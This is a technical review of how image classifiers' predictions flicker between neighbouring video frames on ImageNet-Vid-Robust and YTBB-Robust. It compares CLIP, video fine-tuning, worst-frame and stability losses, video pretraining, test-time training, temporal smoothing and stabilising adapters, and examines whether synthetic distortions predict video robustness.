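### Newer models and smaller versions of CLIP

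*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 models and supports the view that training on captioned images helps with natural distribution shifts in general. Among models with at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet, only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. All three are large models trained to match images with text. The Noisy Student network kept 81%. These figures are averages over several kinds of shift, so they do not measure flicker, and they are not adjusted for the accuracy trend.

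There are few scores for newer models on the two video sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests six smaller versions of CLIP, four of which have a standard counterpart with the same image network. For each video set, it reports only the average of anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy.

| Image network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: standard | CLIP | YTBB-Robust: standard | CLIP |
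|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 50.1 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

CLIP is ahead by 5 to 9 points for the two convolutional networks (ResNets) but behind by 1 to 4 points for the two transformers. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP improves relative robustness on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but their own figures for the transformers contradict this. The standard transformers may have benefited from extra training data, since ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy of 84.2% is high for a network of its size trained only on the competition images.

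An average of the two accuracies does not show the drop between them. An average of 60% could come from 67.5% and 52.5%, as it does for ResNet-50, or from 62% and 58%, which would mean a far steadier model. The results therefore show that caption training does not always beat standard training on these frames, but they do not show which of the two produces less flicker.

Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP was trained on some of the test images or close copies of them. They searched for overlaps in a public collection of 100 million photos that formed part of CLIP's training data, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell when they removed the matching images from the test set. In the video sets, a copy of one frame in the training data would probably help CLIP classify the whole set of near-identical frames. This would raise both anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy, making CLIP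 look more accurate and more consistent than it would be on new footage.

The smaller CLIP models score far below the largest one. On YTBB-Robust, CLIP with ViT-B/16 averages 64.1, while the two accuracies that Shankar and colleagues report for the largest version average 91.9. A difference in the lists of classes is a more likely cause of this 28-point gap than the largest version's bigger network and more detailed input images, since the gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is only 12 points. Wang and colleagues made CLIP choose among ImageNet's narrow classes, which match the YouTube labels poorly. Zero-shot CLIP can instead choose among the video set's own class names. If the largest version did so, the better-matched list partly explains both its 95% accuracy and its small drop.

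## Methods that use the video in training or at prediction time

Most of the networks compared so far learned from separate photographs, which don't show how an object's appearance changes from one frame to the next. Researchers have tried to supply that information by training on video and by combining several frames at prediction time.

### Fine-tuning on video frames

The simplest remedy is to continue training a network on labelled video frames. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust, Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned on every frame of the ImageNet-Vid training set, about 1.18 million frames from 4,000 videos. For YTBB-Robust, they used the training anchors of Gu and colleagues. The table lists accuracies before and after this fine-tuning.

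| Test set | Network | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50 | 67.5 to 80.8 | 52.5 to 65.7 | 15.0 to 15.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-152 | 72.8 to 84.8 | 57.0 to 70.2 | 15.8 to 14.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | AlexNet | 49.4 to 57.3 | 32.0 to 43.6 | 17.4 to 13.7 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50 | 57.0 to 91.4 | 43.8 to 82.0 | 13.2 to 9.4 |
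| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-152 | 60.8 to 92.9 | 46.5 to 84.7 | 14.3 to 8.2 |
| YTBB-Robust | AlexNet | 45.3 to 80.6 | 30.5 to 64.4 | 14.8 to 16.2 |

Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 13 points, to 80.8%, while its drop stayed at about 15 points. This helps anyone who runs the network on video, because it now gets every neighbour right in 66% of the frame sets, up from 53%. But the accuracy trend through the 32 ordinary networks predicts a drop of 14.7 points at that anchor accuracy, so the fine-tuned network is no steadier than its accuracy implies. Before fine-tuning, its worst-frame accuracy was about three points above the trend. ResNet-152 also moved from slightly above the trend to slightly below it. AlexNet is the exception, having moved from right on the trend to almost five points above it.

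The ImageNet-Vid training set contains long runs of near-identical frames with the same label, so ordinary training on it already rewards consistent predictions. For the two ResNets, however, this training did not improve consistency on new videos beyond what higher accuracy would explain.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect on YTBB-Robust, where ResNet-50 gained 34 points of anchor accuracy and its drop fell to 9.4 points. Much of the gain probably comes from learning the right list of classes, since the YouTube labels match ImageNet's categories only loosely. Higher anchor accuracy should also shrink the drop by itself. If the trend for the 43 ordinary networks on this set continued linearly on the logit scale, a network with the fine-tuned ResNet-50's anchor accuracy of 91.4% would have a worst-frame accuracy of about 88%, six points above ResNet-50's.

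That line is a weak guide at such high anchor accuracy, because none of the ordinary networks exceeds 65.2% on the anchors. CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, also falls five or six points below it. One possible reason is that a poor match between class lists causes errors that persist across a clip's frames. A network that mislabels every frame of a clip has no correct answers to lose from one frame to the next. When fine-tuning corrects such a clip, anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy rise together, so the drop stays the same. AlexNet's drop even grew, although its accuracy rose by 35 points.

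Shankar and colleagues also tried richer labels by training an object detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, on ImageNet-Vid frames with a box around each object. They used the class of the detector's most confident box as the prediction for the whole image. Anchor accuracy was 77.6% and worst-frame accuracy 65.4%, a drop of about 12.3 points. The drop was almost three points smaller than for the ResNet-50 fine-tuned as a classifier, but they consider the difference well within the margin of error. Worst-frame accuracy was practically the same for both networks, so the smaller drop came from lower anchor accuracy.

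### Training on the worst frame

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all frames, while worst-frame accuracy depends on the hardest one. Shankar and colleagues therefore tried a training loss that matches the test:

worst-frame loss = max { L(f(b), y) : b ∈ Nₖ(x) }

Here x is a training frame with label y, and L is the usual training loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low score. Nₖ(x) is the set of frames within k positions of x that have the same label. At each step, the program computes the loss on each of these frames and adjusts the weights to reduce the largest loss. This is adversarial training with real frames in place of an attacker's edits, and it needs no search because the list of frames is short.

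| ResNet-50 | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop | Share of anchor accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on video, ordinary loss | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 | 81% |
| Fine-tuned on video, worst-frame loss | 36.2 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 82% |

The drop from anchor to worst-frame accuracy shrank to 6.4 points, but only because the network now recognises little more than a third of the anchors. Shankar and colleagues report that anchor accuracy fell by 31.3 points and worst-frame accuracy by 22.7 points compared with the version trained on ImageNet alone. The fairer comparison is with the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same videos with the ordinary loss, which scored 44.6 points higher on anchors and 35.9 points higher on worst frames. The ratio of worst-frame to anchor accuracy hardly changed.

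The network looks better when judged by effective robustness. The trend, extended down to the network's anchor accuracy of 36.2%, predicts a worst-frame accuracy of about 21%, and the network scores about eight points higher. But a network that mostly gives the same few answers would also lie above the trend, like the program that always answers "dog". The adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 is more accurate than this network on both the anchors and the worst frames.

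Shankar and colleagues still call the loss a promising avenue because the gap did shrink. One likely obstacle is that reviewers checked the test frames, but the training loss can use any nearby frame with a matching label. If a fast pan blurs a frame or a passer-by covers the animal, that frame will usually have the largest loss in its window and determine the update, so the network learns mostly from the worst frames. Training on reviewed pairs, or with a mixture of the average and maximum loss, would show whether this explains the collapse in accuracy.

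### Stability training

A gentler approach keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for inconsistent outputs. The stability training of Zheng and colleagues minimises

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the image x, x′ is a slightly altered copy, and D measures how far apart the network's outputs for x and x′ are. The number α sets how much consistency counts relative to accuracy. For classification, D compares the two lists of class probabilities:

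D = −Σⱼ P(j | x) · log P(j | x′)

where j runs over the classes. Zheng and colleagues call this the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but the formula is the cross-entropy. Unlike the KL divergence, the cross-entropy isn't zero when the two outputs agree. Suppose "fox" and "not fox" are the only classes and the scores for "fox" are 63% for the image and 27% for the copy. The penalty is then 0.94. It falls to 0.66 if both scores are 63%, and to zero only if the network is certain of the same answer both times. The method therefore rewards confidence as well as agreement.

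Zheng and colleagues made the altered copies by adding independent random noise to every pixel. They chose noise because making a network resistant to one specific distortion, such as compression, did not make it resistant to others. They left the noisy copies out of the ordinary loss because including them made the network worse at its original task. In a test of ranking images by similarity, adding noisy copies to the ordinary training data reduced the score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the stronger of two noise levels. To save computation, they applied the penalty only at the end of training and adjusted only the final layers.

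The main results on ImageNet concern JPEG compression.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Original images | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception network | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| With stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |

Both networks were equally accurate on the original images, so a better starting point cannot explain the gain of almost seven points at the lowest quality. Worst-frame training did not produce this kind of evidence. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later found in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* that stability training matches or beats data augmentation for specific distortions and helps more than augmentation with distortions absent from training.

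Neither study measured the effect on video. Zheng and colleagues used the two fox frames to motivate their method but did not report whether it worked on them. Independent noise on each pixel is also quite unlike a head turning or a camera drifting, which shift whole edges and surfaces together. The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, whose logit-pairing methods gained only about one point on YouTube frames. Using a neighbouring frame as x′ would be a more direct test.

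### Learning from unlabelled video

Self-supervised pre-training on video applies a similar idea without labels. The network first learns to produce similar internal representations for frames from the same clip, which show objects as they move and turn, and then learns to classify.

Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, developed such a method, called VITO. It picks frames at random from a clip lasting 2.56 seconds, then crops, flips, blurs or recolours each one. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, z, with the help of an attention module that gives more weight to some regions of the picture than others. For a pair of frames from the same clip, the training loss is

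−log [ exp(z₁ · z₂) / ( exp(z₁ · z₂) + Σₙ exp(z₁ · zₙ) ) ]

The product z₁ · z₂ is large when the two frames have similar representations, and each zₙ represents a frame from a different video. The loss is small when a frame's representation is much more similar to its partner's than to those of frames from other videos. This prevents the trivial solution in which every image gets the same representation.

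The choice of videos also mattered. Standard video collections contain many scenes unlike ImageNet photographs, so Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for clips whose titles named one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept a clip only if an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised the class in at least one of the first 100 frames, which left 1.18 million of about 5 million clips. ImageNet's labels therefore influenced the choice of videos, although the pre-training uses no labels.

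The table shows their scores on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The last column gives the distance from the accuracy trend through the 32 ordinary networks.

| Pre-training | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 67.7 | 52.4 | 15.3 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet without labels (MoCLR) | 64.7 | 50.0 | 14.7 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 | +5.1 |
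| ImageNet with adversarial training | 65.2 | 51.6 | 13.6 | +4.7 |
| Video (VITO) | 70.6 | 57.2 | 13.4 | +4.2 |
| Video (VIVI) | 57.9 | 36.5 | 21.4 | −3.0 |
| Video (CycleCon) | 50.4 | 30.1 | 20.3 | −2.5 |

VITO has the highest accuracy on both the anchors and the worst frames. Its worst-frame accuracy is 4.8 points higher than the network trained on ImageNet with labels, and higher anchor accuracy accounts for about 3.4 of those points. The remaining 1.4 are within the margin of error. DINO, which learned from still images alone, is slightly farther above the trend than VITO and has a slightly smaller drop. VITO is the better choice for someone who needs a ResNet-50 to be right in every frame, but its scores are poor evidence that training on video makes a classifier more consistent.

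VITO's lead of 3 points on the anchors and 5 on the worst frames doesn't show that its advantage grows with time, because the anchors are a random sample and the worst frame can lie anywhere within ten frames of the anchor. Parthasarathy and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same numbers because they describe the anchor as the cleanest frame of the object and worst-frame accuracy as the result at the largest distance in time.

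The two earlier video methods did badly, so learning from video does not guarantee consistency either. In another experiment, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*, trained VIVI on labelled ImageNet photographs and unlabelled YouTube videos together, expecting this to keep predictions stable across neighbouring frames. The drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 15.9 points, compared with 18.1 for a network trained on ImageNet alone.

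The paper describes the combined model as slightly more robust, though within the error bars. But its worst-frame accuracy was lower, at 46.3% against 49.9%, because its anchor accuracy had fallen from 68.0% to 62.2%. Relative to the trend, it gained almost three points. Adversarial training likewise makes predictions steadier but less accurate. The frames in the model's training videos were a second apart, longer than the ten-frame window on either side of most anchors, so the network was never trained on changes as small as those in the test.

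All these comparisons mix the effect of video with the effect of different training images. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) separates them by training the same large transformer on the same head-camera recordings of one child, once as video and once as still images. The video version was more accurate on ImageNet and on altered or unusual images, leading by 12 points on stylised pictures and 9 on sketches. This is better evidence that models learn something about objects from motion itself. However, sketches differ from photographs far more than consecutive video frames differ from each other, so the result does not show whether the video version's predictions change less between frames.

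### Adjusting the network to each test image

Test-time training changes the network's weights during use. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes a network whose early layers feed two branches. One branch classifies the object, and the other predicts how far the program has rotated the image (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Because the program applied the rotation itself, it can check the second prediction without a human label.

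For each new image, the program makes several randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotates them, and adjusts the network's early layers so that it predicts the rotations better. It then classifies the image with the adjusted layers. The standard version takes ten adjustment steps per image and restores the original weights before the next image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so it can adapt gradually to a stream of similar images.

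| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Anchor accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained to name objects only | 62.7% |
| Trained on both tasks, fixed during use | 63.5% |
| Test-time training, standard | 63.8% |
| Test-time training, online | 64.3% |

Training the network on both tasks and then keeping it fixed produced half of the 1.6-point gain. Adjusting it during use added at most 0.8 points, or about nine of the 1,109 anchors. In a second experiment, with a smaller network and seven classes, average accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.4%. Some of the gains by class are based on very few pictures. For example, the rise from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships is consistent with one more correct answer in a class of nine frames.

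These scores cover only anchor frames, so they do not measure flicker. The researchers also shuffled the images before running the online version, so it did not process the frames of a video in order. The online version might help on real video, because nearby frames share their lighting and blur. But it could also cause new flicker, since slightly different weights would classify two almost identical frames.

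*Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (2023) uses the order of frames when it adjusts a model. It tests video classifiers on artificially corrupted clips. These classifiers return one label for a whole clip, so they have no single-frame predictions that could change from one frame to the next.

### Averaging scores over time

Smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and combines its scores from several frames. On a finished recording, a program can average each frame's scores with those of the two frames before it and the two after it. If "fox" scores 1 in four of these frames and 0 in the middle one, the average is 0.8, so the middle frame is still labeled "fox". When the scene changes, the average crosses one half at the correct frame because it includes as many earlier frames as later ones.

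On live video, the same five-frame average has to wait two frames for the future to arrive. The usual alternative is exponential averaging, which uses only the present and the past:

sₜ = β · pₜ + (1 − β) · sₜ₋₁

pₜ is the classifier's score for the current frame, sₜ is the smoothed score, and β is the weight on the current frame. The program only has to store the previous smoothed score, and the influence of older frames shrinks by the same factor at every step.

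Suppose β is 0.2 and an object appears, so that its raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. After n frames the smoothed score is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which gives 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over the first four frames. It passes one half after four frames, or 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second.

By the same arithmetic, if a visible object's raw score wrongly falls from 1 to 0, the smoothed score stays above one half for three frames and falls below it in the fourth. Smoothing therefore removes such an error if it lasts three frames or fewer.

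| Weight on the new frame | Longest error hidden | Frames until a real change passes one half | Time at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 frame | 2 | 0.07 s |
| 0.2 | 3 frames | 4 | 0.13 s |
| 0.1 | 6 frames | 7 | 0.23 s |

A program that hides a three-frame error must also miss a real change for three frames, because the scores look the same in both cases. Changing the weight can shorten this delay only if the program hides fewer errors.

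Exponential averaging is very effective when errors are independent from frame to frame. It then multiplies the variance of the score by β / (2 − β), which is one ninth for β = 0.2, the same reduction as averaging nine separate frames. But errors on the reviewed video frames cluster strongly, and smoothing does little to correct a mistake that lasts for half a clip.

Smoothing can also make a wrong answer permanent. If a classifier alternated between the two scores that Zheng and colleagues report for their fox, 27% and 63%, the smoothed score with β = 0.2 would settle between 43% and 47%. A program with a 50% threshold would then never report the fox, whereas without smoothing it would report the fox in every second frame. The flip rate would fall from 100% to zero, but accuracy would also fall, from 50% to zero.

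Shankar and colleagues did not measure how much smoothing helps on their test sets. Doing so would show how many failures last only one or two frames.

### Stabilising adapters

A fixed averaging weight β smooths still and fast-moving scenes by the same rule. In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) attach small trained adapters to an existing image network, whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters apply exponential averaging to the network's internal values as well as its output. A controller sets β for each value in each frame by comparing the current frame with the previous one, so it can average heavily when little has changed and favor the new values when an object moves.

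A more elaborate version also averages over neighbouring positions in the image. If an object has moved a little to the right, the adapter can take its earlier values from further left, so averaging does not blur it. Both versions use only present and past frames, so they work on live video.

#### How much stability to ask for

Dutson and colleagues train the adapters with a loss that combines accuracy and stability. For a clip of τ frames with correct outputs yₜ and predicted outputs ŷₜ, it is

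Σₜ δ(ŷₜ, yₜ) + λ · Σₜ δ(ŷₜ, ŷₜ₊₁)

The function δ measures the distance between two outputs, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes from one frame to the next. Training gives the network corrupted frames but compares its output with the clean result, so the accuracy term also rewards robustness. If λ is too large, the network can learn to ignore the video, since that gives the most stable output.

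Dutson and colleagues prove that the correct outputs minimise the loss whenever λ is below 1/2. If the prediction for a frame in the middle of a clip is wrong by a distance e, correcting it reduces the accuracy part of the loss by e. The prediction belongs to two pairs of consecutive frames, and moving it by e increases the distance between the predictions in each pair by at most e, so the stability part rises by at most 2λe. The correction therefore lowers the total loss if λ is below 1/2. The first and last frames belong to only one pair each, so any λ below 1 is enough for them.

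An object visible in only one of three frames shows why the limit on λ is 1/2. Its correct scores are 0, 1, 0. Predicting them gives an accuracy loss of 0 and a stability loss of 2λ, while predicting 0, 0, 0 gives an accuracy loss of 1 and a stability loss of 0. With λ = 0.4, the correct scores have the lower total loss, 0.8 against 1. With λ = 0.8, their total loss rises to 1.6, so predicting that the object is absent from all three frames gives the lower loss.

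At the other extreme, if λ is greater than τ − 1, the best strategy is to repeat the first output for the whole clip. The proof treats that first output as fixed. If later predictions move as far as φ from it, each of the τ − 1 remaining frames can become more accurate by at most φ, for a total gain of at most (τ − 1)φ. The movement also adds a penalty of at least λφ, which is larger than the gain when λ exceeds τ − 1. The experiments used training clips of eight frames, so the limit was 7, and with λ = 8 the outputs did freeze.

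When λ is between 1/2 and τ − 1, the result depends on the video. For an object that appears for n frames in the middle of a clip, the correct scores incur a penalty of 2λ, and leaving the object out incurs a penalty of n. A λ of 2 would therefore favour leaving out objects visible for fewer than four frames and keeping those visible for more than four.

The guarantee requires δ to be a norm, such as ordinary straight-line distance, and fails for squared distance. In the example with scores 0, 1, 0, squared distance and λ = 0.2 would pull the middle score down to 0.71 even if the outer two stayed at 0. The proof also concerns the best conceivable outputs, but a real adapter cannot correct each frame separately, so training may still trade some accuracy for smoothness when λ is below 1/2.

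#### Results

The main experiments covered image enhancement, noise removal and depth estimation, which means estimating how far away each point in a picture is. In image enhancement, the adapters reduced the change between consecutive outputs by up to about 35% and brought the pictures closer to the correct result. Averaging with a fixed weight made the output steadier but lowered its quality. In noise removal, fixed averaging inside the network made both quality and stability worse. That network predicts the noise in each frame, which is unrelated to the noise in the previous frame.

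Depth estimation under five artificial corruptions gave mixed results. Lower is better for every measure in the table, and instability is the average change in the output between frames.

| Corruption | Relative error: original | With adapters | Instability: original | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 0.070 | 0.070 | 9.89 | 4.73 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.052 | 0.057 | 7.76 | 4.75 |
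| Missing frames | 0.065 | 0.050 | 14.17 | 4.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.057 | 0.065 | 7.32 | 4.92 |
| Impulse noise | 0.047 | 0.056 | 6.83 | 4.98 |

The adapters reduced instability under all five corruptions, by between 27% and 65%. They reduced error only when whole frames were missing, which is when memory of earlier frames is most useful, and increased it under three of the five corruptions.

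The adapters were trained on the same corruptions used in these tests, while the original depth network was not, so some of the benefit may come from that training. A noise-removal experiment with simulated snow separates the effect of such training from the effect of averaging over time. Image quality, measured in decibels (higher is better), was 18.6 for the original network, 31.3 with adapters alone, 34.3 after retraining the network on snow without adapters, and 35.2 with both. Using both also gave the lowest instability. Averaging over time therefore improves on retraining alone, but if only one is possible, retraining gives better image quality.

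Dutson and colleagues did not include image classification among their main tasks. The nearest equivalent, in an appendix, is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On video from a computer game, adapters reduced the pixel flip rate, the share of pixels whose predicted class changed between frames, from 7.9% to 5.9%. Pixel accuracy hardly changed from 90%, so this is a real gain in consistency. Some of the remaining changes are correct, because objects and the camera move.

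The appendix also has one small classification test, in which a ResNet-50 decides whether a cropped video frame shows a human. An attacker who knew the network but not the adapters altered the frames, and adapters trained against the same attack raised accuracy from 77.0% to 88.8%. Dutson and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, so this test does not measure flicker on unaltered video. They have not published scores for the adapters on ImageNet-Vid-Robust or YTBB-Robust, where a classifier with adapters would also need the frames before each neighbour as input.

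## Whether synthetic distortions predict robustness to video frames

Measuring flicker properly requires labelled video from the setting where a classifier will run, which is expensive to collect. Distorting still photographs costs almost nothing, so Gu and colleagues looked for synthetic tests that could replace video. In 2019 they reported several excellent candidates. A year later, Taori and colleagues found that the colour changes among these candidates predict little about robustness to video once a model's ordinary accuracy is held constant.

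### Two sets of correlations

Gu and colleagues compared 24 networks: 12 designs, each trained once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. They applied ten synthetic distortions at five strengths each and scored the networks by conditional accuracy, as they did for neighbouring frames. They calculated the correlation, r, between each synthetic score and the video score. An r of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

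Taori and colleagues instead correlated effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the accuracy trend predicts. They left out the standard models that define the trend and kept the models with a robustness intervention or extra training data.

| Distortion | Correlation with video: Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues: ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues: YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
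| Translation | 0.97 | No test | No test |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Hue | 0.95 | No test | No test |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial attacks (average) | No test | 0.84 | 0.70 |

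The testbed also includes versions of these distortions saved to disk as JPEG files, which give similar results. For example, the correlation on YTBB-Robust for the saved version of JPEG compression is 0.65 instead of 0.62. All the YTBB-Robust figures predate the 2021 correction to the testbed's scores.

The two studies disagree about the size of the correlations, and their rankings of the distortions are largely reversed, with saturation and brightness near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Translation was the best candidate predictor in Gu and colleagues' study, and it is the distortion most like real video, since a moving camera shifts the whole picture. The testbed has no test for translation, so that result has not been checked there.

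### How accuracy links the two tests

A network that labels 88% of frames correctly usually has fewer borderline cases than one that labels 75% correctly. Changing the saturation or moving to the next frame turns some borderline cases into errors, so the more accurate network does better on both tests. Across 24 networks of varying accuracy, the two scores therefore rise together, even if learning to tolerate colour changes doesn't help a network tolerate motion.

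Conditional accuracy removes only part of this effect, because its lowest possible value rises with ordinary accuracy. For changes between video frames, that minimum is 62% for the least accurate of the 24 networks and 87% for the most accurate.

The formula for partial correlation shows how much of a correlation remains when accuracy is held constant:

r(s, v | a) = ( r_sv − r_sa · r_va ) / √( (1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_va²) )

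If, for example, robustness to saturation changes and robustness between video frames each had a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary accuracy, accuracy alone would produce a correlation of 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, between the two kinds of robustness. The measured correlation of 0.96 would then leave a partial correlation of only 0.32 after controlling for accuracy, which is about what Taori and colleagues found for saturation.

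The choice of networks probably raised the correlations further. The 12 networks trained from random weights are all less accurate than the 12 fine-tuned ones, with a gap of 3.5 points between the groups. Two separate groups can produce a high correlation even when the scores are unrelated within each group. For example, if the groups' averages lie four standard deviations apart on both tests, r is 0.8.

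Gu and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy is the common cause of robustness to video frames and to some synthetic distortions. More accurate networks were also more robust to translation, saturation, hue and brightness, the four distortions for which robustness correlates best with robustness to video. The researchers found no such link with accuracy for noisier distortions, and robustness to one of these, pixelation, does not correlate with robustness to video. Gaussian noise fits this explanation less well, because robustness to it still has a correlation of 0.65 with robustness to video.

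*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) provides separate support. It compares 39 models on 23 robustness measures, including anchor and worst-frame accuracy on both reviewed video sets. All the measures ranked the models in a similar order, and most added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. After subtracting the part of the scores that ImageNet accuracy predicts, Djolonga and colleagues found about one statistically significant pattern in what remained. Models that scored higher than predicted on some tests therefore tended to do so on others, so different kinds of robustness may be modestly linked.

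The same difficulty affects newer work on synthetic tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic distortions with real photographs of bad weather and darkness. Their models performed semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel of a street scene. Average performance under 15 synthetic distortions correlated at 0.76 with performance on the real photographs, and the researchers concluded that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy.

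However, they did not correct for how well each model does on clear daytime pictures, and the results for single distortions give reason for doubt. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), but synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), as did changes in brightness for performance at night (0.27). Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.68). Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect a model in similar ways, but general differences in quality between the models could also produce such a correlation, even if the two conditions were not alike.

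### Training a network to tolerate saturation changes

If tolerating saturation changes makes a network steadier on video, training it to tolerate them should reduce the accuracy it loses between frames. The saturation-trained ResNet-50 in the testbed of Taori and colleagues showed no such benefit. Its accuracy fell by 1 point under saturation changes, compared with 12 for the plain version, but it still fell by 18 points between video frames, compared with 19, a difference well within the margin of error. Lower overall accuracy doesn't explain the lack of benefit, since the saturation-trained network labels 74.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the plain version's 76.1%. Shankar and colleagues measured smaller drops of 13 to 15 points for plain ResNet-50s, so the figures of 18 and 19 points are best compared only with each other.

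Other colour-related training gave similar results. Shankar and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on contrast changes. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell from 38.3% on the anchors to 23.3% on the worst frames, and the accuracy trend, extended down to that anchor accuracy, predicts about 23%. The brightness-trained network did no better than the plain one on YTBB-Robust.

These experiments show that a developer cannot make a classifier steadier on video just by training it on colour changes, but they don't rule out an underlying property that helps with both colour and motion. Taori and colleagues found that training a network on one distortion usually makes it robust to that distortion and few others, so the saturation-trained network may handle colour changes in a narrow way that other colour-robust networks do not. To find such a property, researchers would need to compare equally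 accurate networks whose colour robustness differs for reasons other than training on colour changes.

Taori and colleagues' second explanation for the disagreement is that the data were prepared differently. Gu and colleagues used unreviewed frames, while the testbed used the reviewed sets. Poor frames could distort a comparison between networks, but human review changed the measured accuracy drop by only one or two points, so review is unlikely to explain a fall in r from 0.96 to 0.38. The studies also score consistency differently and, most importantly, compare different models. Gu and colleagues used 24 ordinary networks, whereas the testbed's correlations cover only models with special training or extra data.

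### The influence of adversarially trained networks

Average accuracy under adversarial attack has the highest correlations in the testbed, at 0.84 and 0.70, but this does not show that attacks are a good substitute for video. When Taori and colleagues plotted the individual models, they found that robustness to attacks and robustness to video were largely uncorrelated except among adversarially trained models.

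A small group of extreme models can produce a high correlation across a whole set. The testbed includes about 16 networks built to resist attacks, roughly a seventh of the models in this comparison, and their resistance is far outside the usual range. AlexNet labels 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and 24.1% under attack, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a similar starting accuracy of 57.9% drops only to 56.3%. Adversarially trained models are also steadier between video frames than their accuracy predicts. If a seventh of the models lie five standard deviations above the rest on both measures, r is about 0.75, even if the two measures are unrelated within each group.

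The same group can explain why some correlations are positive and others negative. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) sorted distortions by spatial frequency. High-frequency distortions, such as noise, change fine detail from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency ones, such as fog, change broad areas gradually. On a dataset of small images, adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 68% to 83% and under JPEG compression from 80% to 85%, but lowered it in fog from 90% to 73%. Taori and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained models in their testbed are less robust to changes in contrast.

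These networks therefore handle compression unusually well but fog and contrast unusually badly, and they are also steadier on video. That combination would produce the testbed's positive correlation for JPEG compression and its negative correlations for contrast and fog, even if neither tolerating compression nor being sensitive to contrast helps a network on video. When Shankar and colleagues tested a network trained on JPEG compression, it scored almost two points below the accuracy trend on YTBB-Robust.

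Resistance to weak attacks is not enough to make a network steadier across video frames. A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise classifies 43.9% of photographs correctly under the testbed's attacks, about twice as many as the saturation-trained version (20.5%). Yet a noise-trained ResNet-50 was within about a point of the accuracy trend on both video sets. Taori and colleagues did not publish the correlation without the adversarially trained networks, so it is still unknown how much of the 0.84 depends on them. Their scatter plots suggest that most of it does.

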